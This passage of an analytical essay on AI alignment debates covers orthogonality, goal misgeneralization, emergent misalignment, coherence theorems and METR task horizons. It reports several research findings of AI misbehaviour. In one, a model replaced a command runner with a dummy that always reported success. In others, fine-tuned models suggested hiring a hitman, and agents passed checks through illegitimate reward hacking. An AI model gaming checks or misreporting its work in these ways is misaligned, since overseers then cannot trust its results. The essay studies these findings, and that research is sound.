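This answers the objection that the line between the program's thoughts is arbitrary. The program has a reason to look for thoughts about bribery and off switches, because they help it win. It is equally able to think that other things matter more than Go, but it has no reason to act on that thought. Häggström also claims that "killing all humans has negative utility" would be false for the program, since "negative utility" would mean fewer wins. This is less convincing, because a system that understands people would know what they mean by the words. His better argument is that the system could accept that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and not care.

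Müller and Cannon's first premise also has a gap, because a system doesn't need to exceed people at everything to escape their control. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity if it were better than us in some strategically important areas. Such a system wouldn't need to be any good at moral philosophy, though it would need to understand computers, money and human behavior, and how they connect, which is far more than AlphaGo can do.

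The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that intelligent couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which the argument from moral knowledge denies. The reasoning about keeping goals describes how an agent with a fixed goal would behave, but doesn't show whether intelligent agents have fixed goals.

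### An essay against paperclips

A very intelligent system might recognise that its goal is bad and still have no reason to change it. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer enters an essay competition. It explains that paperclips are useful only for holding paper together, and that a world made of paperclips would have no paper and nobody to read it. The judges consider the essay the best they have read on the subject, and the machine spends the prize money on steel wire to make more paperclips.

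Writing the essay wouldn't show that the machine cares about its conclusions. Dung points out that, under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent system could be the best in the world at writing ethics papers without caring about what they conclude. To write this essay, the machine needed to know which reasons people find convincing. Müller and Cannon would ask why its reflections had no effect on it, and they suspect that moral insight may be impossible without moral motivation. They also ask whether a machine with no motivation at all would be dangerous, but this machine lacks only moral motivation.

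Language models can already state good moral reasons. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking one to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model said no, explaining that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. The paper uses this exchange to reasonably challenge the assumption that a superintelligent system would understand its instructions crudely and literally. But the answer is much weaker evidence about what would guide such a system's actions, because a dangerous system that wanted to seem decent would give the same answer as a decent one. The paper itself notes that a system planning to disempower people would hardly say so.

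New facts could change the maximizer's methods. If it learned that steel paperclips rust, it might switch to plastic, but it would still want paperclips. Someone could change the goal itself by making the maximizer an offer. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the maximizer, can read its source code, and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. It would do the same if the captor demanded some other goal, because the merits of ecosystems play no part in its decision. This is the kind of bargain that Miller and colleagues describe.

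The machine might also change if its goals were less clear and consistent than in the story. Suppose it wanted paperclips but also disliked waste, and had never noticed the conflict. Writing the essay might then change what it pursued, because one of its existing goals would give it a reason to revise another. Häggström thinks something like this explains why people change their goals. We don't know clearly what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different ones, and other people can influence us fairly easily.

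The possibility that an AI could be persuaded to change its goals matters most for flawed systems. The argument that an agent will protect its goal assumes that it has a definite one. An AI with a muddle of conflicting aims might be open to persuasion, as people are. A good essay could improve its aims, but a bad essay, a clever user or its own faulty reasoning could make them worse, so being easy to persuade would not necessarily lead it towards what is right.

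### What remains once the meaning is fixed

The dispute with Müller and Cannon is partly about what "intelligence" means. If it includes being moved by good reasons, then the essay-writing machine isn't very intelligent, and the orthogonality thesis is false in that sense. Yudkowsky replies that this definition doesn't change what the machine does or how powerful it is. If it can surround a star with solar collectors, calling it unintelligent doesn't make it less dangerous to the people in its way. Even *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which rejects a complete separation of intelligence and values, defines intelligence as the abilities an agent uses to achieve its goals, and values as its criteria for choosing those goals.

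If "intelligence" means skill at prediction and planning in both premises, Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation fails. No definition can settle the factual question of whether a system could become skilled enough to escape human control without also acquiring decent motives. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that some abilities require particular final goals.

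The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to offering such an argument. Dung reports that Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, among other evidence, to suggest that people's sensitivity to the moral features of a situation develops together with their sensitivity to its other features. If the same were true of AI, a system without moral sensitivity would also be worse at solving problems. Dung replies that being good at moral thinking is different from caring about morality. A con man, for example, may be very good at noticing what lonely people feel. But Dung leaves open whether the ability to handle many complex real-world tasks can be trained with any goal, or only with some.

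This uncertainty is compatible with a modest version of the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean roughly that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including the moral good. Someone who gives the argument from moral knowledge an even chance of being right still has no guarantee that such a system will pursue the moral good. Häggström similarly reasons that the argument lowers the risk from AI but doesn't eliminate it.

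He also describes a possibility between the two extremes, which Armstrong helped him to see. A system that revises its goals might settle on one of a limited number of sets of goals, some good for people and some terrible. Which set it settled on would depend on the goals its training had given it at the start. By contrast, the orthogonality thesis implies that a system could settle on almost any goals, and the argument from moral knowledge implies that all systems would settle on the same ones.

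## Do trained AI systems learn skills and values together?

Häggström suggested that the goals a system ends up with depend on the goals it got from training. If so, we need to know which goals training tends to produce. In August 2026, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gave a hopeful answer for language models, arguing that they absorb human values from the same texts that give them human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

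### Values that come with the text

People mostly write things their readers will find acceptable, so a language model trained on their writing is likely to produce acceptable continuations. The paper gives the example of a model completing "Killing innocent people is". The model might continue with "evil", but it would almost certainly not call killing a type of motor sport. Similarly, a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would draw on what people have written about machinery and materials. According to the paper, it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if it had learned a process that would work, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

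The paper makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that language models "will by default give ethical answers". The second is that no intelligence can work without some built-in values, because a planner always has far too many options to examine. For example, a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, ways. The real world offers even more options, so a planner needs something to pick out the few worth examining, as values do in animals and people.

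This is a good argument that an intelligent system needs some way of valuing things, but it doesn't show that its values have to be decent. A burglar's values guide his attention to unlocked windows and sleeping dogs as efficiently as a postman's values guide his. The paper also argues that one rigid goal, such as making paperclips, couldn't guide attention in a complicated world. That may be right, but a broad and flexible set of bad values could still do so.

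The claim about defaults fits most people's experience of chatbots. But human writing also includes blackmailers and murderers, real and fictional, and a model that predicts text well has to predict what they would say. The paper accepts that users may get around a model's safeguards, and that AI systems selected for their ability to reproduce could evolve values that conflict with ours. Since defaults can change, a useful test is to change a system's training and see whether it keeps its skills but loses its values.

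### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example of skill without the right goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game with the coin always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

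Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The scoring was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points during training, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

To test whether the agent had instead learned to go to the wall, the researchers built a wall it could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The system also had a critic, which estimates how well the game is going and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest scores to positions next to the wall, but the part that chose the moves went past them, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals.

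To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, the researchers compare how probable a sequence of moves τ would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal and if it came from a device following a fixed rule with no goal. They count the behavior as goal-directed if p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) > p<sub>device</sub>(τ). In a small grid world, a player that reliably went to the place where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. The probability was about 7% for a player that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. The method resembles Armstrong's ice cream test.

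The CoinRun problem was easy to fix. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere even when training varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level. The agent had kept the wrong goal because the original training levels never distinguished it from the right one. It is obvious what to vary in a game, but developers of a language model would have to think of the many ways in which being helpful differs from seeming helpful.

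The CoinRun agent also never learned from human writing, so defenders of the learned-values argument can reasonably say that it isn't a counterexample. A counterexample would have to come from language models.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but its answers on subjects unrelated to programming also changed.

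The researchers asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They had selected those eight questions, and on a broader set of 48 the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

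Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers, such as the malice of hiding a flaw from a trusting user, matters more than their content.

The researchers discarded incoherent answers before counting, so the 20% were all fluent replies. The effect also grew with capability, from nearly absent in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* presents as reassuring the evidence that models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. The effect's growth with capability weakens that reassurance, though the two findings could both be true, since a model can be good at resolving moral dilemmas and still give vicious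 advice.

Base models also became misaligned, so the values in their pre-training text didn't prevent it. The researchers had to ask these models the questions in a programming format, which makes the exact rates hard to interpret. However, models don't always keep their skills when they become misaligned. Betley and colleagues describe a follow-up in which other researchers fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by people. Those models also became broadly misaligned, but their misalignment was closely associated with incoherence.

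### Why bad traits travel together

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* considers two explanations for why training a model to write bad code also changes its behavior on other subjects. The model might treat its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Someone who hides flaws in other people's code is probably unpleasant in other ways, so the model would start to write like such a person on every subject. Alternatively, some of the changes that help the model write bad code might happen to affect its other behavior.

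Researchers can test this inside the model, which represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Certain directions in the space of these numbers correspond to traits. The paper identifies a group of directions that existed before any fine-tuning and are linked to the model's persona. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But removing them from the weight updates made almost no difference, which counts somewhat against the side-effect explanation.

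In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the results depend on what the model was like before fine-tuning. The misalignment varied a lot from question to question, and the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

The learned-values argument seems to be half right. Language models do learn values along with knowledge, but they learn many different sets of values, and a small amount of training can make them act on a bad set.

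These results are mixed evidence for orthogonality. GPT-4o's conduct got much worse while it kept writing fluent answers, as we would expect if skill and values can vary separately. But if every trait varied independently, training on bad code would have changed only the code it wrote. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which isn't about whether one value tends to go with another. The results count more against the idea that we can estimate the chance of a bad AI by imagining a goal picked at random from all possible goals. If a model's values tend to come in combinations common in its training text, an obsession with paperclips is less likely than a random pick would suggest, and a recognizably malicious character is more likely.

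Traits learned together can still change by different amounts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then pushed its activations in a direction associated with honesty. The honesty score rose to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the model's answers were still misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behavior separately because two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

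### When a model learns to cheat

Developers don't normally train models on thousands of sabotaged programs, but they can accidentally teach them reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* found that models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating worse and spread it to other kinds of tasks.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models trained on the company's own coding tasks, after learning to cheat on them, also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute. They couldn't use Anthropic's tasks or its models' weights, so they trained four open models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in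 the instructions but told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 made-up documents, such as news articles and research papers, that described the loopholes. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

Many of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehavior was uneven. One of the worst runs, of a small model called Olmo-7B trained on the made-up documents, had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests. It misbehaved 65% of the time on one test, Frame Colleague, and averaged only about 2.4% on the other five. A second run of the same training misbehaved 39% of the time on Frame Colleague. The documents had already made two of the four models more misaligned before they had any chance to cheat, so cheating can't fully explain the misalignment.

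Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that cheating spread even less to other kinds of misbehavior. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many kinds of coding tasks and let them find the loopholes themselves. Both learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. But on Anthropic's six tests, the training produced essentially no new misalignment. The researchers also tried telling the models during training that cheating was evil, hoping that disobeying would make them worse in other ways, but it didn't. Both models were capable of becoming broadly misaligned, since they did so after fine-tuning like that of Betley and colleagues.

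Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. In unfamiliar environments, the models often stopped after trying the first trick they produced. These models were not trained on documents about reward hacking, which might teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait associated with malice.

If so, different documents might break the connection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this with 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. One of its made-up documents was a cheerful essay about how AI safety researchers had come to love finding exploits. Such documents did not prevent cheating from leading to broader misalignment. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, an innocent reason did prevent it, perhaps because the reason was part of each training example rather than something the model had read elsewhere.

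Learning to cheat changes a model's wider behavior in some experiments but hardly affects it in others. Anthropic's tasks were more realistic than those in the open experiments, which is a reason to take its result seriously. But the experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is hard to tell what caused the wider change.

### Do skills carry over better than values?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that AI systems will at some point work very well in areas far beyond their training, but that their alignment will not carry over. People often summarize this as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

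One reason to expect AI systems to learn skills more reliably than values is that mistakes about facts cause failures. A system that misunderstands steel will build bridges that fall down, whatever its goals are. If it understands steel but has the wrong goal, the bridges will stand and nothing will reveal the problem. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that neural network training favors simple patterns, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". On this view, the main danger isn't that a model will be confused about what its supervisors want.

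Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite, because it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Most of us can tell that a meal is good without being able to cook it. Millidge points out that reward models, which developers train to score another model's answers, are often significantly smaller and easier to train than the models they score. This is good evidence that AI systems can learn what people approve of. But a system can learn this without caring about it, as the essay-writing paperclip maximizer did.

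According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, optimists assume an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, and argue that this motive could guide it in many different situations. Pessimists ask whether the AI has that motive at all. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

To test the claim, researchers could put a model in less and less familiar situations and measure both its skill and its conduct. If conduct usually got worse before skill did, that would support the claim, and the reverse would count against it. CoinRun supports it, although a little variety in training largely solved the problem there. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* seems to support it too. Training a model on "aligned" documents improved its behavior on tests that resembled the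 documents, but had little effect on more realistic tests. However, the effect of "misaligned" documents also faded, so the result may only show that this kind of training is shallow.

Emergent misalignment is evidence that values can carry over to unrelated subjects. Knowing how to write insecure code doesn't help a model answer a question about someone's marriage, but the malice behind the code affected the answer. Good values may carry over too. Betley and colleagues report that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different narrow field. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that skills carry over better than values. How well each carries over seems to depend largely on which differences the training examples showed.

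If an AI that makes many mistakes loses its skills before its values, it will usually be too incompetent to do much harm by the time its goals go wrong, but if its values fail first, its mistakes will do much less to limit the harm. Langosco and colleagues note that failures of skill risk only accidents, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

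Training might give a real system a collection of competing habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, instead of one goal that is simply right or wrong. The CoinRun agent was a little like this, since its two parts responded differently to the wall. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers this possibility and argues that such a system could still be dangerous, because training selects habits for their usefulness and some harmful habits are useful.

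Making a system more reliable wouldn't necessarily correct its goal. Suppose the CoinRun agent had died in half of its levels, and its trainers had responded by giving it more practice with the coin still at the far right. The agent would have learned to survive, because it lost points when it died, but the practice wouldn't have taught it to seek the coin. It would then have run past a coin placed elsewhere more reliably than before.

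## Does competence require coherent goals?

If training gives an AI system a set of competing habits, the habits might still compete after the system becomes very capable. Some writers on AI risk think this is unlikely. They argue that an agent whose choices conflict will waste things it cares about, and that a highly capable agent wouldn't keep doing that, so it will end up acting as if it were maximizing expected utility. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky later developed it. If they are right, the incoherence of today's systems will disappear as systems become more capable.

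The expected utility of an action a is the average of the scores that the agent's utility function U gives to the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability P(s) that the agent assigns to each possible state of the world s:

EU(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

Suppose an agent has to send a parcel. It values certain delivery by train at 7, faster delivery by air at 10, and a canceled flight at 0. If the flight has an 80% chance of leaving, the expected utility of sending the parcel by air is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the agent should choose the plane. The claim is only that the agent's choices will match those of an agent that calculates expected utility, not that it does the calculation itself.

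### Three cents a lap

Suppose an AI agent that books hotel rooms prefers the Alder to the Birch, the Birch to the Cedar, and the Cedar to the Alder. It will pay one cent to move to a hotel it prefers. It starts with a room at the Alder, and a travel site offers it the Cedar for a cent. It accepts, then pays another cent for the Birch and a third for the Alder. Now it has the room it started with and three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the site can repeat the offers, and after a thousand rounds the agent will have spent $30 to end up in the same hotel.

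Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, which means that some other available strategy was better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. It could have refused every offer and kept its money. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the classic argument in roughly these steps before attacking it:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices fit the maximization of expected utility.
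2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So their choices will fit the maximization of expected utility.

People who use the argument typically add that such agents will probably look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist shutdown.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known theorem in this area comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, such as a 70% chance of a room at the Alder and a 30% chance of one at the Birch. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

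- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is. The same goes for any other odds.
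- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it would give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if the odds of getting X were good enough, and would keep Y if they were bad enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The hotel agent has no such function, because the Alder would need a higher utility than the Birch, the Birch a higher utility than the Cedar, and the Cedar a higher utility than the Alder.

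The theorem doesn't establish whether any real agent meets the four conditions, or which outcomes get the high numbers. A machine that counts sand and a devoted nurse could both meet all four. The theorem also doesn't cover money pumps, so concluding that an agent that wastes nothing maximizes expected utility requires a separate argument that breaking any of the conditions makes an agent lose out. The hotel agent's loss of three cents shows this only for preferences that run in a circle.

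### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If someone is indifferent between two envelopes with $10 in each, adding a dollar to either one will settle the choice. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and might still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap still has to do something when it faces the two options, but its preferences violate completeness, so it can't be an expected-utility maximizer.

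An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid being led through a series of swaps that loses it money. Suppose it starts with the egg. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may swap them. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, so it may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent with this rule that swapped the egg for the album would then keep the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg it gave up.

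Thornley argues that the rule protects the agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, and never makes the agent act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can think ahead. Other cited theorems don't help the classic argument. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes completeness, and Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

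The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and argues that agents who try to escape them by sticking to a resolution run into other problems. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms assume completeness and concern what rationality requires. The AI argument instead depends on a prediction about what developers will build, and an agent could break a rule of rationality and still work very well.

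One critic gave Thornley a short proof in the comments that if an agent has a price for every swap and can't be money-pumped, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that this falls far short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but thought the definition was odd. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete example of an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. A committee that acts only by consensus may be such a case. If NATO's members are split between two plans, a small improvement to one needn't win over the countries that oppose it, so the alliance can still lack a preference between them.

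Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, but his agent gives little support to the view that erratic AI is safe. It shows that an agent can lack a utility function without being muddled, since it has to remember what it turned down, look ahead, and keep to its rule.

### Who would run the pump?

Advanced AI probably would not avoid every possible money pump either. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a factory. The first ranks the sites A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the board has the same problem as the hotel agent. Companies still use majority votes despite fierce competition, presumably because nobody is in a position to exploit such cycles by repeatedly charging them to switch from one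 option to the next.

To exploit such a preference, someone has to know about it, want to take advantage of it, and control the agent's options. A thief would usually find it easier to send a fake invoice, which works just as well on an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. Keeping preferences coherent also takes computing power, because the agent has to check every choice against every other, and developers could use that power to make the agent better at spotting fake invoices.

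These objections are compatible with a weaker claim, that developers' efforts to make agents competent will tend to remove incoherence that hurts performance in situations the agents often encounter. So we might expect a coding agent to have consistent preferences about code and still have circular preferences about hotels.

### A utility function for any behavior

Even a proof that advanced AI will maximize expected utility might tell us little about what it will do. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Take everything that has happened to an agent so far, its history h, and let

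U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step by doing whatever it does. This works for a robot that twitches at random. It even works for the hotel agent, which we can redescribe as a traveler who likes changing hotels and will pay three cents for the round trip.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply on the same forum, accepts the logic but says it overlooks that a system will tend to look goal-directed if it is useful to model it as maximizing something. "It wants to win at chess" is a short description that predicts thousands of moves. The twitching robot's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so it predicts nothing we didn't already know. This seems right, but we learn which kind of system we have by watching it, and we couldn't have derived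 it from a theorem beforehand.

Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She defines goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. The "force" in her title is a more modest claim than a proof. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concedes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, though the two are likely to go together.

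Other defenders say that Shah's utility function doesn't matter here because of how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning usually scores results, and an agent that paid to go around in circles would score worse than one that didn't, so training would remove the habit however we described it. This is a good reply, but it depends on what developers reward. If they rewarded agents for changing hotels, training would produce agents that did so. Shah's post leaves room for this kind of argument, because he set out to refute only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness. He treated the chance that people will build goal-directed agents as a separate question.

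### The argument from long tasks

The practical argument needs no theorem. Long tasks demand persistence, developers train AI agents to complete long tasks, and so training favors persistence.

Persistence makes an unreliable agent more likely to finish a long task. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete all of them without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of success rises to about 90%, even though it makes mistakes just as often. To repair a mistake, it has to keep track of what it was trying to achieve and return to it. Training that rewards finished work will therefore strengthen this ability along with accuracy, but it need not make the agent's preferences more coherent.

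*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can handle. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

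A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. But a long task can't just be many separate short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

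METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its estimates. For comparison, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's earlier figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1.5 hours |
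| Companies' internal models, early 2026 | 16 hours or more | 3 to 4 hours |

The figures for 2026 are very uncertain. METR's 12-hour estimate has a range of 5 to 61 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

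By June, METR could no longer find the upper limit of AI models' abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

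*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports METR's newest results and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the practical argument, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Training probably favors persistence most strongly in such work, and we know less about how an agent behaves when nobody can define success exactly.

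### What the gap between 50% and 80% means

The early-2026 public models could do half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, but they succeeded four times out of five only on tasks that take about an hour and a half. The size of this gap suggests an explanation other than AI being too erratic to keep at anything, although the gap looks like support for that view.

If an agent had the same small chance of going off course in each hour of work, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. The estimate is 1.5 hours, and the other rows of the table also show a wider gap than a constant rate would produce. The agents therefore fail more of the short tasks than they would if they went off course at a constant rate and, if METR's curve is right, complete more of the long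 ones.

The likely reason is that an agent fails at some tasks whatever their length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kelly and colleagues found a similar mixture in their test of easy questions. An agent like this can be unreliable, because we can't be sure it will manage its next task, and still persist for a long time at the tasks it is able to do.

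The gap is also no reason to expect reliability to stay low. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends and expects the same at higher levels of reliability, though it doesn't have enough suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon. If so, the tasks that agents can do dependably, though several times shorter than those they can do half the time, are getting longer at about the same pace.

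### Whose goal is it?

An agent that persists at the tasks people give it may or may not have goals of its own. Movers will spend an hour getting a piano up six flights of stairs, and try the window if the staircase is too narrow, without any wish of their own to have the piano upstairs. The customer supplies the goal, and the movers pursue it only until the job is done. An AI agent could work the same way. *contra strong coherence*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reliably wins at Go and doesn't "get distracted" by anything else. Its persistence has never given it goals outside the game.

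On this view, the persistence is a property of each run of the agent, not of the model. The same model can try to fix a bug in a payroll program in one run and look for a cheap flight to Lisbon in another, and its weights need not contain any aim common to both. An agent could therefore become extremely good at long tasks without ever acquiring a final goal that outlasts them.

The other answer is that movers do have a goal on every job, which is to be paid. Similarly, training gives a model thousands of different assignments but always rewards a high score. A tendency to keep going until the checker accepts the work would help with nearly all of them, so training would strengthen it. The model would then bring that tendency to every new task, whatever the user asked for. Metavert reports a METR result that fits this account. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16%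 of the apparent successes to be illegitimate, which points to reward hacking.

These runs show that an agent can work through a long task and produce a result its user didn't want. They don't prove that the agents had a lasting desire for high scores. Yudelson and Ivanov's models seemed to have learned a set of tricks for passing tests, and such tricks could produce the same 16%.

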